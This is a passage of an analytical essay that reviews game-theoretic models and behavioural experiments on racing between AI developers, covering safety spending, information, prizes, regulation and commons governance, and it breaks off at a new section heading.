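The lag model is less reliable as a guide to accidents because it assumes that risk arises only when a firm deploys a capability. In the model, a dangerous system inside a laboratory harms nobody. *Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that danger comes from development itself.

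### When knowing a rival's position adds danger

An older model suggests that greater openness can be harmful, though it looks clearly good in this one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

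With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

A team that knows neither side's capability can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but weak teams win only against other weak teams. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind, and close contests are fairly common.

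The ranking can change when the teams are less hostile. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the same formulas give a risk of 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, and measure decisiveness with a number m. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20.

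In the main simulation, with two states and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When capabilities are public, a state that is far behind can see that gambling on safety won't win it the race, but two close rivals can also see that cutting corners might decide it. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners achieves little, so the second effect is weak.

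Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with missiles and satellites. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its true capabilities. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind in a satellite race, so they revived a delayed programme and launched their own satellite four months later.

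The missile example supports the argument of Emery-Xu and colleagues less well than it seems to. The American force grew from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the United States had learned the truth, and something other than ignorance must have kept it going. They picked one example for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, so the examples illustrate the model but don't test it.

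### Knowing who is ahead and detecting a breach

These results don't contradict Fudenberg and Koh's, because information has different effects in the models. In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each competitor chooses its level of safety once. It can't promise anything, check whether its rival keeps a promise or respond if the rival doesn't. Information about a rival can only change how tempting it is to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms choose continually, so information also lets each firm make its own restraint depend on the other's.

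Both older papers allow for this. Armstrong and colleagues remark in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information plays a different role where agreements are possible.

An AI company could, in principle, let rivals detect a breach without telling them exactly where it stands. An evaluator might confirm that none of its models exceeds an agreed limit, while keeping its results and methods private. But if both companies are working right up to the limit, each can also infer from a clean report that the other is level with it. That is harmless while the agreement lasts, but if the agreement collapses, both know they are in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect the most danger.

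Detection can itself encourage firms to delay stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and the risk ends only if both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that both stop by a definite point when each sees immediately that the other has stopped. When detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster detection also means that a firm loses less by continuing until it sees its rival stop, and each would prefer to stop second.

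In the next version of the model, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, because each loses so little by waiting. Even faster detection can then restore it. A modest improvement in monitoring may therefore do harm if neither firm is prepared to stop first.

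### Short races and long ones

The threat to race after a breach works only if there is time to carry it out. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who compete over multiple rounds for a final prize and tend to copy strategies that do well. Some always take safety precautions, some never do, and others take them in the first round and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

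Suppose developers who skip precautions work 1.5 times as fast. In a short race, if skipping precautions throughout carries less than a 33% chance of disaster, developers as a group are better off skipping them. If the chance is above 78%, safe behaviour spreads by itself. Between 33% and 78%, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour tends to take over. In one simulation of a 100-round race with a 75% chance of disaster, unsafe developers made up 81% of the population in the long run.

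Copying a rival's behaviour doesn't help in a short race, because the unsafe developer gains its lead in the first round and keeps it. In a race of a million rounds, the final prize matters little compared with the gains along the way, and retaliation has time to work. With the same 75% chance of disaster, unsafe developers made up only 13% or 20% of the population, depending on how often monitors caught them. Copying was most useful when monitoring was weak. Han and colleagues add that announcing that AGI is imminent might speed up the race and reduce precautions.

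In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm wins for good, because profits continue until a disaster and a rival can always respond. The results are therefore more relevant if AI development is a long commercial contest than if one breakthrough would give the leader a permanent lead. People who expect such a breakthrough can accept the mathematics and still doubt that firms will pace themselves.

### What the model leaves out

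The model has only two firms, and both have the same profit function. With more firms, each would have more rivals to watch and would have to count on more of them to show restraint.

The model also assumes that the firms agree on the hazard. Real AI developers disagree about it, and this could matter more than secrecy. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 1.2. The first thinks racing together is worth 0.43 and pacing only 0.40, so it will race even if it fully trusts its rival and can see everything the rival does. The other can slow down while it has a lead, but it can't make its rival slow down too. Better monitoring wouldn't solve this. Both firms would need to accept the same evidence about the danger, or somebody would need the power to impose a limit on the firm that didn't.

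Safety progress is also set outside the model, so a firm can't speed it up by moving staff or computing power from capabilities to safety. If firms could do this, they wouldn't have to slow down as much, and pacing would be easier to sustain than in the model. But if safety researchers need to study the newest AI systems, slower development might also slow their research, and firms would have to slow down even more.

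## How much speed comes from the prize and how much from shared risk

The prize and shared risk both give AI developers an incentive to hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fake intimate images as an example of harm that falls on outsiders, since the victims suffer harm that the developer of the image generator does not. Fudenberg and Koh included versions of both incentives in their model, but they asked when firms could pace themselves, and their answer doesn't show how much of a race's speed comes from each incentive. Gan (2026) tries to measure this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

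### What a month of delay must buy

The model covers three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. It spends a fixed 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab, such as losing control of an AI, wipes out what all three stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth as much as the three businesses together.

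Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to danger at each level. With Gan's parameter values, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two thirds, which makes delay worthwhile. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down.

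The hurdle is how much one more month of delay must reduce the risk for a lab to accept the delay. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of danger over the whole period, so a hurdle of 1% means the extra month must lower this sum by 0.01.

Suppose first that a common rule sets the same research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. They all finish at the same time, so a month's delay only postpones the payoff and doesn't affect who wins the prize. The labs discount later gains at 3% a year, so the delay lowers the payoff's value by 0.25%, which is the hurdle.

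If a racing lab delays by a month while its two rivals carry on, discounting again lowers its expected payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of the prize also falls, from 33.3% to about 31.7%, and since the prize makes up half of each lab's expected payoff, this lowers the payoff by another 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%. But the lab's own systems account for only a third of the industry's risk, so its delay removes a third of the risk that the same delay by all three would remove. The month is worth taking only if a delay by all three would lower the hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The chance of catastrophe at the start of that calculation is 75%, and a cut of that size would bring it down to about 73%.

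In general the racing hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. Gan sets it at 0.075, which means that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The 8.3% then consists of 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the shared risk that each lab leaves out of its reckoning, and 7.5 for the contest.

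### Removing one cause at a time

Gan then recalculates the race without the contest by awarding the prize by lottery, regardless of the order in which labs arrive. Gan also removes the shared-risk problem by making each lab count all the danger its own research adds. The table gives the results. The 37 months in the second row come from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
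|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest remains, each lab counts all the risk it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, each lab counts a third of the risk it adds | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. The prize's share of that reduction depends on whether the contest is removed first or second. Removing it first lowers the chance by 63 points, or 91% of the reduction. If the labs first count all the risk they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. The average over the two orders is 65%.

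The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so neither alone produces anything close to the full race. When a lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, every reason to hurry, including the hope of winning, weighs three times as much against that danger. Of the 7.5 points that Gan assigns to the contest, 5 would disappear if the labs counted the full risk and the prize stayed the same.

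The split between the prize and shared risk also depends on how dangerous the race is to begin with. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's part of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
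| Contest's part of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

In the less dangerous case, the shared risk that labs don't count explains more of the gap, on average, than the contest does. This is because labs need less incentive to go fast when going fast is safer, so a weaker contest is enough to produce the same speed in the model.

### What Gan assumed and what the model found

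Gan set the racing speed in advance, assuming that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and then adjusted the contest sensitivity until the labs in the model chose to do so. At that speed, discounting and uncounted risk could explain only 0.75 points of the hurdle, so the contest had to account for the rest. Gan warns that the contest's large share of the hurdle mostly reflects the assumed speed.

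The risk figures are assumptions too. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation. Gan uses them as a scenario without claiming they are estimates. The 25% is the group Samotsvety's forecast of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

Fitting the contest in this way attributes to the prize any speed that has other causes. The most obvious other cause is what labs believe about the risk. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, the model's labs go faster than the assumed speed even with no contest. Speed alone therefore can't distinguish labs that believe the risk is 10% from labs chasing an enormous prize. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimate of the chance of disaster is between 5% and 10%. Gan replies that the surveys cover all possible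 futures, while the model concerns a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. That is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us what the people who run the labs believe.

The model is more informative about what happens when only the prize changes. If the prize falls from a half to a quarter of the industry's value, at the same contest sensitivity, racing labs cut their research share from 50% to 8.4%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If arriving first matters half as much, the effect is almost the same. If it matters twice as much, the labs spend all they can on capability research and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. These exact numbers aren't reliable either, but they show how strongly speed can respond to the prize when the law stays the same.

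### More firms

When a new lab joins the race, each existing lab has one more rival whose chance of winning the prize it can take for itself. Each lab is also responsible for a smaller share of the total risk, if the total stays the same. In Gan's model, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. With two labs, they use 11% of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, they use 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%.

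These figures assume that a fourth lab adds danger only by changing how the labs behave. If each lab also brings its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others enter, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which run from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result from different assumptions in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in disaster. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety.

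They also find a critical market size. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than this, but when it is larger, achieving AGI has negative expected value and the firms race anyway. Dziuda gave the reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out will suffer the disaster along with everybody else, so it may as well join and hope to win.

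A firm can have reason to join a race that leaves every firm worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Three firms are able to build AGI. If any of them does, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, including those that stayed out. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 10. Even a firm certain to win has an expected payoff of −2, since 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that stays out while the other two race can expect −8, but if it joins them with a one-in-three chance of winning, it can expect −6. It therefore joins, although all three firms would be better off if nobody built AGI and each got zero.

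*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that, in the race for AGI, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each rival's decision, leaving only the fear of coming second. It cancels out completely only if one more competitor joining doesn't change the probability of catastrophe, as in the example above. If joining makes catastrophe more likely, the competitor has some reason to stay out, but a weaker one than the public would want.

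Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Governments therefore can't assume that cutting AI firms' resources would make AGI safer. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may help where there are few competitors, because those firms have room to spend more on safety as well as speed. Fewer competitors could also mean higher prices for customers, but Gan's model doesn't include prices.

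### Restraint by one lab, open findings and audits

If only one of Gan's three labs adopts the research share that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. With one competitor almost out of the contest, each rival already has a better chance of winning and gains a little less from going faster. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would bring if it applied to all three labs.

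When the prize is small compared with the business each lab keeps whoever wins, a modest slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors respond to a commitment to caution by becoming more cautious themselves, provided they believe it. The whole industry can then end up safer and better off.

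Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all the labs would fail, because each would gain by speeding up again. This conclusion follows from the assumption that each lab chooses its speed only once, so no lab can respond when another breaks the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, which is why pacing is sometimes an equilibrium.

In Gan's model, full publication removes both reasons to race and lowers total research to the level of the common rule, without any authority to set one. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them advance together and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also makes every other lab's systems more advanced, so the lab has to consider the risk across the whole industry.

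Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab would keep its head start until it published, and it could use any findings it withheld to pull ahead. Foreign developers could also read whatever American labs published, a problem Gan mentions but leaves out of the model.

Audits reduce risk much less when labs remain free to choose their speed. If auditors get every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, development becomes safer at any given speed, so the labs speed up, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, whereas the same safety share under a common rule would bring it down to 4%. Labs also speed up if safety research becomes 25% more productive, so the risk falls only to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach at the old speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,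 a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for audits but not for limits on pace, to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

The model probably exaggerates how much labs would offset better safety. Its labs reach 75% by giving customers no computing power, which doesn't lower their payoffs because Gan leaves out revenue from customers. A real company needs that revenue to buy more chips. We also can't tell from the model whether audits would help labs trust one another, since its labs never respond to anything they learn.

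### When firms would rather go second

A prize for being first does not always make firms rush. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can each launch an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. Launching reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after one period. If only one firm launches early and its product proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

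Suppose two firms have products so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. A safe product earns 1 in each period, an unsafe one costs 1, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55%. Private testing never misses a fault, so launching now is a needless risk. Each firm can expect 0.225 if both wait and 0.175 if both launch. The paper's formulas, which give these values, show that whether the firms wait depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps.

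| Early firm's later market share | If the rival waits: launch or wait | If the rival launches: launch or wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.260 or 0.225 | 0.175 or 0.090 | Both launch |
| 65% | 0.193 or 0.225 | 0.175 or 0.158 | Both launch or both wait |
| 60% | 0.170 or 0.225 | 0.175 or 0.180 | Both wait |

The rows differ only in the reward for being early. The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. With an advantage of 65%, the game becomes a stag hunt, and Choi and colleagues attribute any rush to the fear of missing out. With an advantage of 60%, nobody rushes.

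Competition can also hold firms back. If private tests are unreliable, a launch is a useful experiment, and when the products are alike, both firms learn from it. Each firm would then like the other to go first. Suppose the chance of an unsafe product is 60%, tests catch three quarters of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market. If its rival launches, a firm can expect 0.16 by waiting and 0.10 by launching too. If its rival waits, it can expect 0.07 by waiting and only 0.04 by launching. Both firms therefore wait, although each could expect more if both launched.

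Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because the firms together earn less than they could. The public may still benefit, because in the model an unsafe product can harm society much more than the firm pays in liability. When that harm is large enough, it is usually better that neither firm launches early.

As the danger rises, the firms in the model move from racing to this kind of waiting. At a still higher level of danger, neither would launch early even if the two acted together. The lack of governing law is the same in all three cases. Making firms pay for more of the harm they cause helps, but it leaves the prize in place. Choi and colleagues show that two competing firms may still launch too early, even under liability rules that would lead them to do what is best for the public if they acted as one.

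### What a common rule changes

In Gan's model, the racing hurdle is 8 points higher than the hurdle under a common rule. The prize and the uncounted risk account for all 8 points, and the lack of an authority adds no separate term. A common rule removes both incentives to hurry. A lab still wins the prize, but it can't win by hurrying when all must keep the same pace, and whoever sets that pace for the good of all the labs has to count the danger to all of them. If the payoffs didn't favour speed, the rule would make little difference, as in the bottom row of Choi and colleagues' example.

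This supports the modest reading of the missing-authority explanation, in which the lack of an authority allows developers to race but something else drives them to do it. It is weak evidence against other causes, because all these models assume firms that respond only to payoffs and so could hardly show that a badly designed board or an ambitious founder was to blame. The models do offer a reason why a company might race and ask for regulation without hypocrisy. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

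What the rule requires matters as much as which labs it binds. In Gan's main scenario, a law that held every lab to the 25% safety share but didn't limit speed would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe. The rule that lowers the chance to 6% nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power and stretching the timeline from 18 months to almost six years. If governments would tolerate no more than a year's delay, the best common rule allows 7.7% of computing power for capability research and leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%. Even then, whoever finishes first would still win the prize, so a lab could still improve its odds by secretly breaking the rule.

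## Experiments on racing and restraint

The firms in these models work out their best choice and make it. Real people may not, so researchers have put them in similar games and paid them according to how they played. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of strangers compete in a simplified AI race with no regulator. Much older experiments on shared resources also had no regulator, but varied whether players could talk to or fine one another.

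### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online. Each participant played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Each player then saw the other's choice, earnings and risk, and who was ahead.

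The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. A losing player faced no such risk.

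The paper's formulas give the expected earnings, in points, of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum is 10%, two players do slightly better if both always play Unsafe, so their haste is closer to ordinary competition than to racing. At 60% and 90%, the game in the table is a stag hunt.

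But players could change their choice from round to round, which made a small risk very tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. The other can win by half a step with a single Unsafe choice. Even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

### The two planned tests

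Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, so they first had everyone pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The main analysis covers 338 people and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round on. It supports neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The data are compatible with a true difference of up to roughly six percentage points in either direction, but not with a large one. The similarity is surprising because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect a payoff only a quarter as large at 90% as at 60%. The gambles people picked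 didn't predict whether they chose Unsafe either.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing how people played the other two. In that version people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than in the others in a simple comparison. But the three versions ran in separate periods between June 2024 and July 2025 and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. People may still respond to a large change in danger, but these results are weak evidence that they do.

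### Following the rival

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For people who had themselves just chosen Safe, the coefficient for the opponent's last choice is 0.607 in the fullest regression. The regression models the logarithm of the odds, so the odds ratio is e^0.607, or about 1.8. If such a person had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe choice by the opponent, the chance would rise to about 65% after an Unsafe one.

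The evidence for an effect of race position is weaker, although the paper's title emphasises position. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression omits the person's first-round choice. For people who had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates show a lead making another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

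In this game, a player who has made more Unsafe choices than their opponent is always ahead, by half the difference. People inclined to choose Unsafe therefore tend to be ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their position from the effect of their inclination.

Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than planned tests because researchers who examine many possible patterns will find some by chance. If they test 20 patterns with no real effect behind them, on average one will still look significant at the usual 5% level. Choosing among statistical models also makes chance findings more likely. In the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, the coefficient for the opponent's last choice falls to 0.282, an odds ratio of 1.3, and just misses significance (p = 0.057). That model may be too strict, since it gives each pair its own baseline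 and so excludes lasting differences between pairs, some of which copying could have produced.

The opponents' choices weren't randomly assigned either, so the pattern doesn't prove that one player's haste caused the other's. Both players could have been reacting to something earlier in the race. Copying is still plausible, because players in other repeated games often match their opponents' behavior, as do the conditional strategies in theoretical models of racing.

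Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but they never varied that pressure. Every participant had one rival, a £2 prize, a full view of the other's choices and no regulator. Their results therefore can't show whether people would have been more careful with an authority over them, a smaller prize or less information. The game also had no shared risk, since one player's setback never harmed the other.

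### Promises and fines in a shared pool

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, varied the institutions to test the common assumption that only an outside enforcer can solve the commitment problem when the temptation to cheat is strong. The title alludes to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

Their experiments involved a common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, where whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) summarises the design and reports results from the same three researchers' 1994 book. Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could invest the tokens at a fixed return or put them into a shared pool, where each token earned less as the total grew. Players took home between $15 and $25.

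The numbers Ostrom gives fit a simple formula. If a player puts x tokens into the pool and the whole group puts in X, the player's gain over the fixed return is proportional to

x(72 − X).

The group gains X(72 − X), which is highest when X is 36. But if seven players put in 8 tokens each, the eighth gains x(16 − x), which is highest when x is also 8. Everyone investing 8 is therefore an equilibrium. The total is then 64 tokens, and the group gets only about 39% of the maximum gain.

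A player with more tokens can gain more by cheating. Suppose the group agrees to stay at the best total, an average of 4.5 tokens each. By the formula, a player who keeps to the agreement gains 162 units. A player with 10 tokens can gain 305 by putting in all of them, and a player with 25 can gain 410 by putting in 20.

When players could neither talk nor punish anyone, groups with 10 tokens each reached 34% of the maximum and groups with 25 reached 21%. The table shows how the 25-token groups did under other rules.

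| What players could do | Share of maximum yield | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine one another | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking helped a great deal even though nobody enforced the players' agreements. Each player still chose alone and anonymously, and the others learned only the group's total. Players broke their agreements 25% of the time when they had talked once and 13% when they talked before every round. Groups with 10 tokens reached 99% when they could talk repeatedly.

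Players used these conversations to work out the best total and divide it up, but the arithmetic alone doesn't seem to explain why talking helped. Ostrom cites a 1995 experiment by Moir, who told players which joint strategy would earn the group most. Their behaviour changed for one round and then reverted. Ostrom thinks talking also let players make an agreement, come to trust one another as most of them kept it, and scold the group when somebody broke it.

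Players had to pay a fee to fine someone else. When they couldn't talk, they imposed so many fines that the costs outweighed the gain from better behaviour. They did much better with the same power to fine after talking. Groups that had voted to adopt fines did best, and their players broke agreements only 4% of the time. That figure leaves out groups that voted against fines, so part of the success may have come from the kind of people who voted for them.

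### Restraint without an authority

The experiments in which players could only talk are good evidence that the lack of an authority is not enough by itself to cause overuse. No outsider could punish anyone in either the silent or the talking groups, yet the yield rose from 21% to 73% when players could talk.

The experiments with fines are less clear about how people behave without an authority, because the experimenters partly acted as one. The players decided whom to fine, but the experimenters had created the system and deducted the fines from players' earnings at the end, so nobody could refuse to pay. Rival companies could sign a contract with penalties, but they would need a court to collect them.

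The potential gain from cheating also mattered. Groups that could talk before every round reached 99% when members had 10 tokens each, but only 73% when they had 25 each and could gain more by cheating. An agreement that holds when the gain from cheating is small may therefore fail when it is larger, even if the rules and means of communication stay the same.

The AI race gave players no such chance to make promises. If they did copy one another, the same habit could spread haste without an agreement and support restraint when both sides have agreed and started well. This is a reasonable guess from two different games, but neither experiment established it. Neither compared its players with a group under an outside regulator, so the results can't show that promises work as well as regulation.

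### From players to AI companies

These players competed for a few pounds or dollars, whereas an AI company could gain or lose billions. This difference could bias the results either way. A larger prize makes cheating more attractive, as the 25-token groups suggest, but people may also worry more about a serious accident than about losing £2. Company leaders also answer to investors and employees, who may not forgive them for keeping a promise that hurts the company.

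Two or eight players can watch one another and reach an agreement more easily than a whole industry that includes foreign rivals and firms that do not yet exist. The players also had reliable information. In the AI race experiment, each player saw the other's choice immediately. In the commons experiments with talking but no fines, players saw only the total, but they could tell from it that somebody had cheated. AI companies can keep new systems private for months, and this kind of delay can undo pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Players also knew the exact odds of a setback or the exact return on the pool, while AI developers disagree about how much danger they face.

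People do manage shared resources outside the laboratory. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes Lam's study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. After allowing for differences in the systems' surroundings, Lam found that those governed by farmers were in better condition, delivered more water and grew more food than those run by a government agency. But farmers in Nepal have long had the authority to set and enforce rules for their own systems, and they can see the resource they share.

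Ostrom lists conditions that make such self-government more likely, including easily obtained and reliable signs of the resource's condition, a shared understanding of how it works, trust, patience, and freedom from outside authorities who might overrule the users' rules. AI companies have no agreed measure of danger and often don't trust one another. Competition law may also limit what they can agree on.

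Even when these conditions hold, Ostrom expects someone to support new rules only if the benefit to them outweighs the combined burden of negotiating the rules, changing their behaviour and policing everyone afterwards. For the leading AI company, changing its behaviour could mean giving up its lead.

### How to separate the causes

A better experiment would vary authority, the prize and information independently. It could use the AI race game, modified so that each Unsafe choice raises the chance that both players lose everything. Researchers would randomly assign pairs, during the same period, to one of eight versions that combine changes to these three factors.

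| Cause | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | No regulator | A third participant can fine Unsafe choices |
| Prize | 100 points for the winner, none for the loser | 60 points for the winner, 40 for the loser |
| Information | Players see each other's choices after every round | Players see them only when the race ends |

The total prize stays at 100 points, so only the reward for being ahead changes. In every version with a regulator, the regulator sees all the choices. Otherwise, hiding choices from rivals would also hide them from the regulator, and the researchers would be changing two things at once.

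A regulator's fines also change the players' payoffs, so comparing races with and without a regulator wouldn't show whether the authority itself mattered. The researchers could test this by adding a version with no regulator in which Unsafe development pays less, by as much as the fines cost on average. If players behaved the same way in both versions, the regulator would be affecting them only through payoffs. If they were more careful under the regulator, it would also be affecting them in another way, perhaps by reassuring each player that the other would hold back.

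The experiment could also measure racing directly, which nobody can do in the real industry. Before the race, each player would name a pace for both players to follow. In some races, the computer would make both players follow one of the two answers, so they would have a reason to answer honestly. Racing would be measured as the difference between the pace players named for both and the pace they chose when each set their own.

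If racing almost disappeared with the 60–40 prize and no regulator, the strong version of the missing-authority explanation would be wrong for this game. That version would seem much more plausible if racing continued regardless of the prize and the information, and stopped only under a regulator.

About 360 players would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change from any one of the three causes, if people's choices varied as much as in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. That number would be enough even if the two members of each pair behaved identically. The study would need about four times as many players to test whether one cause changes the effect of another by ten points, for example whether a regulator matters more when rivals can't see each other.

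The commons literature has models for parts of this design. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) describes later experiments that added direct regulation, monitoring and votes on the rules. Some were run with people who make their living from shared resources. The nearest equivalent for an AI race would be engineers and managers who have had to decide whether a product was ready to release.

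## Scientists racing to publish protein structures

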